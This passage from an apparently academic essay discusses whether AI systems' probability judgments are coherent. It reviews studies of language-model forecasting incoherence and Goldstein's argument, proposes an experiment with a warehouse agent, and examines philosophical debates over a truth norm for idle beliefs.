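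More coherent models also tended to be more accurate. The rank correlation between coherence and accuracy was 0.91, where 1 would mean that both measures put the models in the same order. One would expect this if good forecasting methods produce coherence as a by-product, but the correlation doesn't show that either causes the other. Some of the models may have seen news from the test period in training, which would have improved their accuracy.

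Random variation explains little of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence. When Andrews and Sarkar asked it every question five times, 95% of its answers were the same each time, and averaging the five answers made it only slightly more coherent.

### Irrelevant remarks and related questions

Adding a note to the question had a much larger effect. Andrews and Sarkar tried seven notes from an imaginary user, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way". Most of them made GPT-OSS-120B significantly less coherent, and some increased its incoherence about tenfold. The largest increases came from a note expressing optimism about the stock and one offering a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%.

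A number like 70% in the note could make a model's credences incoherent. Suppose the model would otherwise give 0.5 to an event and 0.5 to its complement, and the note moves each answer a tenth of the way towards 0.7. Both become 0.52, so they add up to 1.04 instead of 1.

When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 events into one query, the incoherence almost disappeared, shrinking to about the size of a rounding error. Asking about an event together with its complement also made the answers more coherent, but asking about pairs of events with a looser logical connection made them less coherent. GPT-OSS-120B could apparently make its probabilities fit together when the related questions were all in the same query, which resembles the repair on demand described earlier.

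The models' credences were more incoherent on questions that linked two stocks or two days, partly because a longer list of questions gives a bookmaker more bets to offer. But when Andrews and Sarkar kept the number of questions fixed and changed only how tightly they were linked, a bookmaker could still make more profit from the more tightly linked sets, by 0.00097 per unit staked for two stocks and 0.0021 for two days.

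### Returns two, five and ten years ahead

Andrews and Sarkar also asked about the return on a single trading day 2, 5 or 10 years after the original date. Nobody can check these answers yet, and no model can have seen the outcomes in training, so these questions are the study's closest match to questions about Saharan sand. Average incoherence was 0.0080 at two years, 0.0070 at five and 0.0077 at ten.

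These figures are between three and four times the 0.0021 for next-day returns, but the comparison is imperfect. Andrews and Sarkar don't name the model they used for the distant dates. It was very probably GPT-OSS-120B, because their total of 345,500 queries to that model matches exactly if these questions are included, with the usual 14 events, 100 stock-days and five repetitions.

However, the long-range questions were also worded differently. They told the model to assume that the company would still be listed, to give no probability to its disappearance, and not to confuse one day's return with the return over the whole period. Smaller wording changes affected coherence elsewhere in the study. For example, GPT-OSS-120B's next-day forecasts were significantly more coherent when the introduction mentioned the next three days than when it mentioned the next two. The extra incoherence at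 long range could therefore come from the wording rather than the longer forecast period.

The comparison among the three distant dates is fairer, since only the number of years differs. If coherence weakened as an answer became harder to check or use, the ten-year answers should have been the least coherent, and they weren't. But even two years is too far ahead for anyone to have corrected the model, so this is weak evidence that checking makes no difference.

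A model can also answer all these questions by estimating from the 60 past returns how often each range comes up, which gives much the same figures for a day in 2035 as for tomorrow. Its coherence about 2035 would then be a by-product of a method it also uses for tomorrow. That supports the by-product explanation for distant questions of a familiar kind, but not for subjects where the model has no such method.

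### Inconsistency that survives rewording

In the stock questions, the logical relations were visible in the events themselves. Potash tested a relation that runs through something the model has to infer. In the earlier example of the textile plant, the model has to judge from the Gazette's record whether it is careful or careless. The law of total probability then requires:

P(closes) = P(careful) · P(closes | careful) + P(careless) · P(closes | careless)

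Potash asked seven models for each part separately and measured the gap between the two sides in log-odds. Near a probability of 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. GPT-6.1 Sol had the smallest average gap, 0.08, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 0.12. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the largest, 0.37.

A gap can arise because a model's answers vary with the phrasing, or because its judgments really disagree. To tell these apart, Potash asked some questions in three wordings. Gaps of +0.3, 0 and −0.3 would suggest instability, while three gaps of +0.3 would suggest a persistent inconsistency. Since three unstable answers rarely average exactly zero, he subtracted the part that chance would leave behind:

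persistent gap² = average of (mean gap for each question)² − σ²/3

GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap between wordings of the same question, 0.26. But GLM's persistent gap was 0.11, too small to distinguish from zero, while Gemini's was 0.28. Asking each model several times and averaging its answers would remove much of GLM's inconsistency but not Gemini's. These estimates are rough because they rest on only 83 cases per model.

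Potash found no link between how long models reason and how coherent their answers are. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 used 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while three less coherent models used between 4,400 and 7,200. Those models differ in many other ways, so comparing different wordings of the same question gives better evidence. When one wording led a model to reason for longer, its answers were neither more nor less coherent.

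In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave models invented problems about classifying proteins, with every probability stated, and checked how they revised their credences as results came in. Without reasoning, the models soon departed from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for such revisions. Three of the models also had a reasoning mode, and with it on they came close to the exact answers on the simpler problems. Some reasoning seems necessary for coherence on problems like these, but more of it doesn't reliably help.

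### Goldstein's argument that incoherence is unavoidable

These results bear on Goldstein's 2024 argument, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, that language models are bound to be open to Dutch books because of how they produce text. A model assigns probabilities to possible next words, then outputs either the most likely word or one drawn at random according to those probabilities. When someone asks how likely an event is, the model therefore picks a likely answer to the question, which is not the same as working out how likely the event is.

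In the following version of his example, a delivery might come on Monday or on Tuesday, but not on both. The model divides its confidence among three hypotheses about the chances:

| Hypothesis | Weight | Monday | Tuesday | Monday or Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

If the model always gives the most likely answer, it gives 30% for Monday and 40% for Tuesday. It also gives 30% for "Monday or Tuesday", because the second and third hypotheses both imply that figure and have a combined weight of 0.6. It would then pay $30 and $40 for $100 tickets on the two days and sell a $100 ticket on "Monday or Tuesday" for $30, losing $40 whatever happened. A person who gave the hypotheses the same weights would average them and get 21%, 25% and 46%, which are coherent.

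Goldstein concluded that a larger model would have the same problem. His argument assumes that the model gives equal probability to answers that mean the same thing, so that "yes" to one question is as likely as "no" to its opposite. It also assumes that the model could state any of several probabilities when asked for one. He allowed for an exception when all the questions come up in one conversation, because the model can then fit each answer to the ones before it.

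Andrews and Sarkar found that none of their 15 models was perfectly coherent across separate sessions, which agrees with his conclusion. But the argument doesn't imply any particular amount of incoherence, and the amount varied by a factor of about a hundred among the models, even though they all produce text one token at a time. The smallest amounts would hardly matter in practice.

His mechanism also seems to explain little of what GPT-OSS-120B did. A model that drew its answers at random from the weights in the table would give the same answer about Monday five times in a row less than 2% of the time, but GPT-OSS-120B repeated its answer on 95% of questions. Its answers were stable but not quite consistent with one another.

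The assumption about meaning fails for at least one model. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) asked Qwen3.8-27B whether a label applied to a text and, separately, whether it didn't. The two probabilities of "yes" should add up to 1, but their sum was off by 0.293 on average. When the model wrote out its probabilities instead, the sum was off by 0.122. Goldstein presents the assumption as an ideal, so these results don't refute him, but they do mean the incoherence can begin before the model picks a word. Li and colleagues also tested Jev, a system that returns a probability directly instead of writing an answer. Its sum was off by 0.064, about five times what its random variation would explain.

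Andrews and Sarkar's result for all 14 events together supports the exception for a single conversation, and so does a later comparison by Filbry and colleagues. They asked models about 30 scenarios based on forecasting questions, both in separate chats and within one dialogue. With separate chats, they could usually construct a Dutch book in more than half of the scenarios. Within one dialogue, they could do so in 10% of the scenarios for Gemini-2.5-Pro and in only one for Gemma-4-31B.

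It is then unclear whose credences are incoherent. Goldstein distinguishes the underlying model from the "agent of the context", which exists only for the length of a conversation. If the model is the agent, it holds incompatible credences. If each conversation has its own agent, and one gives 0.6 to "odd" while another gives 0.6 to "even", they are more like two people who disagree, and neither need be incoherent.

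### Why answers can't settle the question about idle credences

In all these studies, the researchers asked a model questions and examined its answers. Giving an answer is a choice, so none of the credences they measured, including those about 2035, was idle in the strict sense. A model may also have no probability for an event until someone asks about it, in which case the studies measure how it forms credences rather than stores them.

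Smolin and Wilder found that language models' stated probabilities only roughly match the degrees of belief inferred from their other answers.

Low incoherence can also be a sign of overconfidence. Dragonevskiy found that a model with seven billion parameters was almost perfectly coherent after training against simulated traders, but also almost certain of its answers to most questions.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

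A better test would reward an agent for its decisions about some variables and measure how coherent its credences are about others. No published experiment appears to have done this, but two come close.

Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, trained networks on reward alone in mazes and similar tasks where the network couldn't see everything. They measured how much the network's memory revealed about the correct probabilities, given what it had observed. During training, the memory came to hold more information about variables that mattered for reward and less about those that didn't. This suggests that an agent trained only on reward may lose its opinions about irrelevant matters instead of keeping incoherent ones, although the study didn't measure coherence.

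Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) did measure coherence in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*. They trained a language model on about 50,000 questions based on news stories, then found the improvement in consistency mentioned earlier on a separate set of long-term questions. However, the training rewarded forecasting in general, so the separate questions tested the same skill.

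The experiment could use a simulated warehouse with twelve variables, each with three possible values. One might be whether a lorry comes early, on time or late, and another whether a distant city has sun, rain or snow. The agent would receive equally good reports about all twelve, in the same format. During training it could buy and sell tickets on six of them, and its profits would be its only reward. The researchers would choose those six at random for each agent, so that any difference between traded and untraded variables would come from the reward and not from the subject matter.

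They would then stop all learning and offer tickets on the six unpaid variables for the first time. Until then, the agent's credences about these variables would have guided none of its choices. Each offer would go to a fresh copy of the agent, so no copy could adjust one price to fit another. The price at which the agent switched from buying to selling would give its credence, and a linear program would measure how incoherent its credences were. Because each variable has three values, the test would also expose an agent that gave 0.5 to everything, since its credences in the three values would add up to 1.5 instead of 1.

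A second group of agents would train in the same way but also predict all twelve variables. The researchers would need to read the internal states of both groups before making any offer, in case the offer itself led the agents to correct their incoherent credences. They should train the program that reads these states on the paid variables alone. If they trained it on outcomes of the unpaid variables, it would learn frequencies that add up to 1 and could create the coherence it was meant to detect.

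| Finding about the unpaid variables | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| With reward alone, as coherent as the paid ones | A method learned where it pays carries over to where it doesn't |
| Incoherent with reward alone, coherent with prediction training | The coherence comes from training on prediction, not from the agent's goal |
| Incoherent in both groups | Designers who want coherence there would have to train for it directly |
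| Incoherent inside the agent, coherent when it trades | The agent repairs its credences on demand |
| No information about them inside the agent | The agent probably has no credences about them to repair |

Even the first finding wouldn't show that the agent had a reason to be coherent about the unrewarded variables, since it might have only one way of forming credences. To test for a motive, the researchers could make clear which variables would never earn a reward, then let the agent give up a small part of its reward to correct any incoherent pair of credences. An agent that cared only about reward would leave the unrewarded pairs alone. If it corrected them anyway, it might value accuracy for its own sake, or it might be following a habit it had learned from the rewarded variables.

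## The truth norm for belief where nothing is at stake

An agent that gave up some of its reward to correct credences it would never use might value accuracy for its own sake. Many philosophers hold that beliefs ought to be accurate whether or not the believer cares about accuracy. If they are right, the warehouse system's credences of 0.6 in "odd" and 0.6 in "even" are defective even though they have never caused a delay.

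### An argument for coherence without choices

In *Accuracy and Coherence*, Joyce revises an argument for coherence that he first published in 1998. He treats a credence as an estimate of a truth value, which is 1 for a true proposition and 0 for a false one. The closer the estimate, the better, so a credence of 0.8 in a truth is more accurate than one of 0.6. Joyce argues that incoherent credences are less accurate than some coherent alternative, whatever the facts are.

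Suppose the warehouse system assigns credences to claims about the weather on its site exactly a million years ago. It gives credence 0.3 to the claim that it was raining and 0.5 to the claim that it was both raining and thundering. The system is therefore more confident of rain with thunder than of rain, which breaks the coherence rule that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) calls No Drop.

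If it was raining and thundering, both propositions are true, and the system's Brier score is (1 − 0.3)² + (1 − 0.5)² = 0.74. A credence of 0.4 in each would have scored 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72, which is slightly more accurate. There are three possible cases:

| Weather | Credences of 0.3 and 0.5 | Credences of 0.4 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Rain and thunder | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Rain without thunder | 0.74 | 0.52 |
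| No rain | 0.34 | 0.32 |

The second pair, 0.4 and 0.4, is more accurate than the first in every case, which philosophers call accuracy dominance. The system can discover that the second pair is better without learning anything about the ancient weather.

A graph with the credence in A on the horizontal axis and the credence in "A and B" on the vertical axis shows why such a pair exists. The three possible cases are the points (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0), and the coherent pairs fill the triangle with those corners. The Brier score is the squared distance from the system's point to the corner that represents the truth. The point (0.3, 0.5) lies outside the triangle, and the nearest point in the triangle, (0.4, 0.4), is closer to all three corners than (0.3, 0.5) is.

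The same is true of any finite set of propositions. Let c be a set of incoherent credences, p the nearest coherent set, and w the truth values in any possible case. Then:

|c − w|² ≥ |c − p|² + |p − w|²

This follows from Pythagoras's theorem, because the lines from p to c and from p to w always meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. Since |c − p|² is positive, p is closer to the truth than c in every case. In the weather example, |c − p|² is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, which is the smallest improvement in the table.

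This argument uses only the credences, the possible cases and a measure of distance, and doesn't involve any choice. Joyce emphasises that believing is not an action, and that a poor score is a criticism of someone's beliefs, without implying that they should have done anything differently. He also allows that an agent may have strong incentives to hold inaccurate beliefs. The argument is therefore well suited to idle credences, but it can show that the sand credences are flawed without giving the system a motive to repair them.

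The argument borrows a principle from the theory of choice, roughly that it is irrational to take an option when another is better in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an objection to using this principle for beliefs. Suppose a mind-reader will make X true if your credences in X and not-X are 0.8 and 0.1. If you have any other credences, he will make X true or false, whichever makes your credence in X more inaccurate. Some coherent pair is closer to the truth than 0.8 and 0.1 whether X is true or false, yet you would become less accurate by adopting it. One response restricts the principle to cases where your credences don't influence the facts. The number of grains in the Sahara doesn't depend on a warehouse computer's credences, so the argument about sand still applies.

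### How to measure accuracy

The argument needs a measure of accuracy, and its conclusion depends on which measures are acceptable. Joyce proves his theorem for sets of propositions of which exactly one is true, such as "odd" and "even". He assumes three things about the measure:

- *Truth-directedness.* Moving some credences closer to the truth, and none further away, always improves the score.
- *Coherent admissibility.* No coherent set of credences has a rival that scores at least as well in every possible case.
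- *Continuity.* Scores are finite and never jump as credences gradually change.

Under these conditions, each incoherent set of credences has a coherent set that dominates it, and nothing dominates a coherent set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a related theorem that requires the measure to be continuous and strictly proper.

The conditions exclude one natural measure of inaccuracy, the sum of the distances between credences and truth values, without squaring. By that measure, credences of 0.6 and 0.6 about the sand have an inaccuracy of 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 whether the number is odd or even. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 also score 1, so switching to them does not reduce inaccuracy. No pair can score below 1 in both cases, because credences of a in odd and b in even score (1 − a) + b if the number is odd and a + (1 − b) if it is even, and these two scores always add up to 2.

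The philosopher Patrick Maher defends the plain measure, pointing out that people often use it, as when they average a student's marks. Joyce replies with the example of a fair die. Someone who gives credence 1/6 to each face has a total inaccuracy of 5/6 + 5 × 1/6, or about 1.67, however the die lands. Someone who is certain that no face will come up has an inaccuracy of only 1. The plain measure therefore ranks a logically impossible view above the obviously sensible one in every case.

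This reply relies on coherent admissibility, and Joyce gives a reason for accepting that condition. For any coherent credences, a person could know that they match the objective chances and know nothing else relevant. Those credences would then be the right ones to have, so a measure shouldn't rule them out in advance. Joyce acknowledges that his proof depends heavily on this assumption. But the assumption doesn't presuppose his conclusion, since one can accept that coherent credences are sometimes right without accepting that incoherent ones are always wrong.

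Aaron Bronfman raised a different problem, which Joyce explains with an analogy. Suppose there are two plausible theories of well-being. On one, people in Boston would be better off in Sydney but worse off in Coober Pedy, a remote Australian mining town. On the other, the reverse is true. Both theories imply that some Australian city would be better for Bostonians, but it doesn't follow that they should move to Australia. Similarly, each acceptable measure of accuracy might favor a different coherent set of credences, and adopting any of these sets might risk a loss of accuracy by the other measures.

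For the sand credences, this problem is less serious. Any strictly proper rule that scores each credence separately and on the same scale gives a penalty s(1, x) for credence x in a truth and s(0, x) for credence x in a falsehood. If the system gives x to both "odd" and "even", its total penalty is s(1, x) + s(0, x), because exactly one of them is true. This total is twice the penalty that someone with credence 0.5 would expect from x, so strict propriety makes it lowest when x is 0.5. Under every such rule, then, credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would get a lower total penalty than 0.6 and 0.6, whether "odd" or "even" is true.

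The rules stop agreeing if they can give the two propositions different weights. Suppose a rule multiplies the squared error for "odd" by three:

| Credences in odd and even | Number is odd | Number is even |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.84 | 1.24 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.81 | 1.21 |

Now 0.55 and 0.45 dominate the original credences, and 0.5 and 0.5 do not. But by the ordinary Brier score, 0.55 and 0.45 would be worse than the original pair if the number were even. No coherent pair dominates 0.6 and 0.6 by both rules. However, "odd" and "even" answer the same question, and it is hard to see why accuracy about one should matter three times as much as accuracy about the other. Bronfman's objection is stronger for credences that connect different subjects. Joyce replies that only one measure is correct in any given context, even if nobody knows which.

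Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2019), in *Epistemic Decision Theory’s Reckoning*, doubt that accuracy can be measured numerically if it is independent of preferences. Numbers for ordinary utility get their meaning from choices. Someone who likes oranges much more than apples will risk getting nothing for a better chance of an orange, and the size of the risk they accept shows how strong their preference is. Accuracy scores have no such basis if they are independent of anyone's choices. Placing credences and truth values on the same scale from 0 to 1 doesn't provide one, since colours and musical notes could be placed on that scale too without making red closer to middle C than to blue.

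This objection applies to the sand credences because making them coherent involves a trade-off. If the number is odd, lowering both credences to 0.5 makes the credence in "odd" less accurate and the credence in "even" more accurate. Calling the result an improvement requires some way to compare the two changes. If defenders of the accuracy argument base that comparison on the system's choices, their argument loses the independence from choice that made it relevant to idle credences.

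### How much trivial propositions count

Even with an agreed measure of inaccuracy, someone might care less about accuracy on some subjects than on others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of weighting the number of blades of grass on a lawn less heavily than the fundamental constants of the universe. If inaccuracy about the sand has weight w, moving from 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.5 and 0.5 lowers the weighted inaccuracy by 0.02w, so the second pair dominates the first for any w above zero. If w is zero, every pair of credences scores zero and there is nothing wrong with 0.6 and 0.6.

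If a scoring rule is derived from the decisions an agent expects to face, it gives zero weight to accuracy on any question that the agent is certain won't affect a decision. The truth norm can therefore criticise the system's credences about sand only if accuracy has some weight apart from its use in making decisions.

Joyce discusses a condition, extensionality, that would provide this. It requires accuracy to be measured in the same way for every proposition, so accuracy about the sand would count as much as accuracy about the lorries. Supporters can say that a question's practical importance affects how much depends on getting it right, but not how close a credence is to the truth. Critics can say that being right about something important seems a greater success. Joyce leaves readers to decide between these views.

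*Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1* (2011) sets out a dilemma presented by the philosopher Stephen Grimm. If true beliefs have value only on matters of interest or importance, it is hard to explain why people criticise careless beliefs about trivial matters, such as a guess that there are eighteen specks of dust on a desk. But if all true beliefs have value, then so does a true belief about the specks of dust, which Grimm finds very implausible.

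Comparing the inaccuracy of agents that have opinions on different questions is also a problem. By the total Brier score, credences of 0.5 and 0.5 have an inaccuracy of 0.5, but a system that deleted both would have an inaccuracy of zero. A system that only minimised its total inaccuracy would therefore delete its opinions about the sand. Using the average score removes that incentive but creates another because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, an agent whose only credence is certainty in a tautology has a perfect average. Joyce's argument avoids both results by holding the set of propositions fixed, so it compares different opinions about the sand but gives no reason to have one.

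Berker (2013), in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, rejects the view that what one ought to believe depends on the value of states such as true belief, because that view leads to implausible trade-offs. Worsnip, in *Epistemic Normativity is Independent of Our Goals*, imagines an angel who offers to make all your other beliefs true if you believe that 2 + 2 = 5. Accepting would make you far more accurate overall, and it might well be worth trying to acquire the belief, but Worsnip says the belief would still be irrational. If so, a truth norm must be more than an instruction to maximise the number of true beliefs.

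### The too-few-reasons objection

Another defense of the truth norm starts from evidence. People normally think that strong evidence for a claim is a reason to believe it. Epistemic instrumentalism explains this by the believer's goals, since true beliefs help people get what they want and following the evidence is the best way to have true beliefs. In 2003 the philosopher Thomas Kelly objected that evidence gives people reasons to believe a claim even when believing it serves none of their goals. This is called the too-few-reasons objection because instrumentalism seems to imply that people have fewer reasons than they actually do.

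*Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1* cites examples from Kelly, who had no goal of having true beliefs about whether Bertrand Russell was right-handed or whether a certain street in Bakersfield, California, was one-way. Worsnip's example is the number of unicycles in Mexico City. He sees no strong reason to investigate it, but if he came across good evidence that there were 5,327, he would have a strong reason to believe that.

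Other examples involve truths that someone wants to avoid. Max missed the last episode of his favourite series and plans to watch it tonight. A reliable colleague, thinking Max has seen it, tells him that a certain character dies. Believing this will spoil Max's evening, but he still seems to have good evidence that the character dies, and therefore a reason to believe it.

*Normativity in cases of epistemic indifference* reports an experiment in which participants generally agreed with Kelly about cases of indifference. But a significant number also found the cases hard to accept as he had described them. Someone who tacitly assumes that Max might benefit from knowing the ending isn't judging a case in which no goal is served.

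We can specify that the warehouse system's opinions about sand serve no goal. If Kelly is right, the system could still have a reason to lower both credences to 0.5, because it has no evidence favouring either answer and knows that exactly one is correct.

### Whether true beliefs are always useful

One instrumentalist reply is that true beliefs always have some chance of being useful. Max might hear a radio competition with a question about how the series ended, or meet someone he likes who wants to talk about it. The philosopher Mark Schroeder developed a version of this reply in which even a slight chance of promoting a goal is a reason.

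Willoughby, himself an instrumentalist, rejects this reply in *Against Universal Epistemic Instrumentalism* (2023). He describes a version of Max who cares only about finishing work and watching his programme, and who is correctly certain that an all-powerful god will prevent his belief about the ending from affecting either goal. The belief then has no chance of being useful. A warehouse system would be in the same position, even without a god, if it were correctly certain that nothing it does will ever depend on the sand.

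Willoughby's main objection is that reasons of this kind are too common. Ignoring the evidence also has some chance of helping Max, but nobody thinks this gives him a reason to ignore it. Schroeder therefore has to explain why people recognise slight reasons to follow evidence but overlook equally slight reasons against following it. Willoughby argues that any good explanation would answer Kelly's objection by itself, so Schroeder would no longer need the slight reasons.

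He adds that hardly anything is useful in every situation. No one can use the rules of Twister to plan a typical funeral or a knife to lead a relaxing meditation. It would be surprising if following evidence were an exception.

### Social goals and general habits

Other instrumentalists look beyond the believer's own goals. Michelle Dyke traces epistemic reasons to the aims of the communities people belong to, so a scientist who didn't care about some measurement could still have a reason to be accurate about it because the scientific community wants to know. Grimm suggests that people should have accurate beliefs partly because others might need the information. *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1* objects that people have no general duty to preserve whatever others might find useful. For example, you may crumple a sheet of paper even though somebody might want it flat.

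A social account might apply to a chatbot, since many people rely on its answers. The account has little bearing on the warehouse system's opinions about sand, because nobody ever hears them.

Adam Leite and Hilary Kornblith instead emphasise the value of following evidence as a general policy, because someone who ignores evidence on trivial matters may find it harder to follow it when the stakes are high. Willoughby replies that following the evidence serves a goal in the ordinary way when it helps to maintain a useful habit, but that in some cases it serves no goal. In those cases, the policy's usefulness on other occasions gives no instrumental reason to follow it. Willoughby imagines a version of Max who is about to die and wants only to watch his programme first. This Max has almost no future in which good habits could benefit him.

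Worsnip makes much the same objection. Both objections assume that one can separate the present case from the habit, which may be difficult for a person. It is easier for a program that stores its credences in a table. Errors in two entries about sand need not lead to errors in the entries about lorries, unless a single procedure fills in the whole table.

### Accepting that there is no reason

The simplest instrumentalist reply is to deny that there is any reason in such cases. Willoughby (2022), in *Embedded Epistemic Instrumentalism*, takes this position and tries to explain why it seems wrong. He compares accuracy with health. Health serves so many goals that people usually talk as though everyone has a reason to be healthy, without adding "if it serves your goals". Accurate beliefs are at least as widely useful, so treating evidence as if it always gave people reasons is efficient and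 misleads them only in very unusual cases.

To test this view, Willoughby imagines a brain that appears by chance in empty space, with no body and no goals. He has no strong intuition about whether norms of belief apply to it, but would bet that they don't. Christensen, by contrast, had the intuition that incoherence would be a defect in the beliefs of agents that have no preferences. The two could be talking about different things, since a belief can be defective even if the believer has no reason to correct it.

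Willoughby also argues that his opponents must accept a coincidence. He thinks people came to value accurate beliefs because such beliefs are useful, and that it would be suspiciously convenient if they also had a value unconnected with their usefulness.

Willoughby's explanation fits people better than it fits some machines. People have varied goals that change over time, so they can rarely be sure that a fact will never matter. He can therefore treat the exceptions as rare and strange. But a system with one fixed goal and a large memory might have thousands of credences that serve no purpose. On his view, it would have no reason to make any of them accurate.

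Steglich-Petersen and Skipper, in *Instrumental reasons for belief*, propose the intermediate view that evidence gives someone a reason to believe a proposition only when there is already a reason to seek the truth about it. One of their examples is the claim that either the earth isn't flat or the number of tables in Shanghai is odd. Everyone has excellent evidence for this because the earth isn't flat, but on their view hardly anyone has a reason to believe it. They still hold that one may believe something only if the evidence supports it. On their account, the strength of a reason to believe something depends on how much reason there is to seek the truth about it and how likely the belief is to be true.

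Applied to credences, this view implies that the warehouse system would have no reason to form an opinion about the sand, but that it shouldn't have credences its evidence doesn't support. It could comply by changing both credences to 0.5 or by deleting them. This seems more plausible than a duty to acquire true beliefs about sand.

Worsnip accepts that people needn't form beliefs about questions they have never considered, but he thinks this changes once they consider one. Someone who is deliberating about the unicycles and has decisive evidence that there are 5,327 can't simply have no attitude. Failing to reach a conclusion would count as suspending judgment, and the evidence rules that out. The warehouse system isn't deliberating about the sand, so this argument would apply to it only if something made it consider the question.

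### Reasons that don't depend on goals

Worsnip thinks evidence gives people reasons because it makes a belief fitting, meaning that the proposition merits belief. He compares belief with fear. If a growling tiger is about to pounce, you have excellent reasons to be afraid, even if tigers can smell fear and being afraid makes an attack more likely. Your fear would then work against your goals, but the tiger's size and teeth would still be reasons to fear it. Worsnip argues that hope, regret and admiration work in the same way, and that instrumentalism can't easily explain the reasons for them.

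This account doesn't require true beliefs to be valuable, so it avoids Grimm's dilemma. A belief about specks of dust can be unfitting even if nothing good would come of correcting it. Worsnip also denies that reasons to believe what one's evidence supports are more mysterious than instrumental reasons. Instrumentalists take it as basic that people have reason to believe what furthers their goals, and he sees no advantage in that over taking evidential reasons as basic.

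Still, Worsnip's strongest evidence is how people ordinarily talk about reasons, and Willoughby has an explanation of that talk. Neither seems to have a decisive argument about an agent whose goals are as narrow as the warehouse system's.

### Whether coherence itself is required

A reason to follow evidence is different from a reason to be coherent. Kolodny doubts that there are any requirements of formal coherence as such, but someone could share his doubt and still criticise the sand credences. The system has no evidence that favours either answer, so its evidence supports a credence of 0.5 in each of "odd" and "even". That alone makes each credence of 0.6 too high. If the system corrected them one at a time, they would end up coherent without any rule that they must add up to 1.

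Worsnip's account leads to the same conclusion. If fitting credences are the ones that match the evidence, then fitting credences about the sand are coherent, and the system has a reason to adopt them whatever its goals are. Worsnip defends evidence as a source of reasons, and his argument doesn't depend on a separate requirement of coherence.

Those who think coherence matters in itself can reply that one can see something is wrong with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 without knowing the evidence. Accuracy dominance supports this reply, because the system can discover that a more accurate pair exists by adding its two credences, whatever its evidence is.

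But the theorem shows only that some coherent pair would be more accurate, and not every coherent pair would be. An agent that aimed only at coherence could move to credences of 0.99 and 0.01, as in the earlier example of a faulty repair, which would probably make it much less accurate.

Dominance and evidence can also favor different corrections to incoherent credences. Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson imagine someone who knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, but who gives 0.7 to heads and 0.6 to tails. Every pair that dominates these credences by the Brier score changes the 0.7, the one credence that matched the evidence. The evidence supports 0.7 and 0.3, but that pair doesn't dominate the original, because if the coin lands tails its Brier score is 0.98, which is worse than the original's 0.65. An agent who knows that her credences are incoherent knows that they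 need correcting, but she needs evidence to find the right correction.

The quintillionth digit of pi shows more clearly that coherence and evidence can call for different credences. The system's credence of 0.1 in each of the ten possible digits seems a sensible response to what it knows. The total Brier score of these credences is 0.9² + 9 × 0.1² = 0.9, while certainty in the correct digit would score 0. Since the digit is the same in every logically possible case, certainty in that digit dominates. A system that doesn't know the digit can't use this result. If all ten digits are instead treated as open possibilities, nothing dominates the ten credences of 0.1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettigrew has built on a suggestion of Hacking's to explore accuracy arguments for agents that don't know all the logical facts. Such arguments could support simple forms of coherence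 about the sand without requiring logical omniscience.

### What a truth norm could explain in an AI

Even if there is a truth norm and it applies to the warehouse system, it might not explain anything about the system's credences.

If the system itself valued accuracy, it would want its credences to be coherent. Suppose it would give up v hours of lorry time to reduce its Brier score by 1. Repairing the sand credences would then be worth 0.02v hours, and finding the digit of pi would be worth 0.9v hours, or 45 times as much. It would repair the sand credences if that meant giving up less than 0.02v hours, but it would probably not look for the digit, because finding it would take an enormous amount of computation. Strictly speaking, its sand credences would no longer be idle, because they would affect its decisions about what to compute.

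This would be an ordinary outcome-based motive. It would explain the repair even if there were no truth norm, just as a desire to collect stamps explains why someone buys them even if no norm favours stamps. The form of the desire would also matter, since a system that wanted low total inaccuracy might delete its opinions about the sand.

A system can have beliefs without wanting them to be true. Some philosophers say that because belief aims at truth, anyone who has beliefs must share that aim. *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1* reports Kelly's reply that the aim of a heart is to pump blood, but a person with a heart need not have that aim. Similarly, the function of a program's memory may be to store accurate information even though the program's only goal is to deliver goods.

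The people who train a system might instead be the ones who accept the norm. If they think a machine's beliefs ought to be accurate on every subject, they might penalise incoherent answers about deserts as well as deliveries. This training could make the system coherent without giving it any desire for accuracy. But the designers' belief in a truth norm would explain the coherence, and the training would have the same effect even if no such norm existed. Designers might also use these penalties for a practical reason, such as expecting customers to ask about unfamiliar subjects.

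The remaining possibility is that the norm holds but nothing in the system responds to it. The credences of 0.6 and 0.6 would then be wrong and would stay as they were. Worsnip notes that many philosophers see a connection between reasons and motivation, such as that a reason must be able to move someone who has it. Evidence about unicycles does move people to form beliefs, even when the beliefs would serve none of their goals. A machine can similarly change its credences whenever it receives evidence on any subject. But it does so because of its program or its training, which is a by-product explanation. The resulting credences would be good according to the norm, but the norm wouldn't have produced them.

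Understanding the norm might not change this. *Kornblith on Epistemic Normativity* questions whether there is a purely epistemic reason to *want* one's beliefs to be true. A warehouse system could follow every step of Joyce's proof, agree that credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would be more accurate, and still leave its table unchanged because no delivery depended on it.

### What someone who rejects the norm can accept

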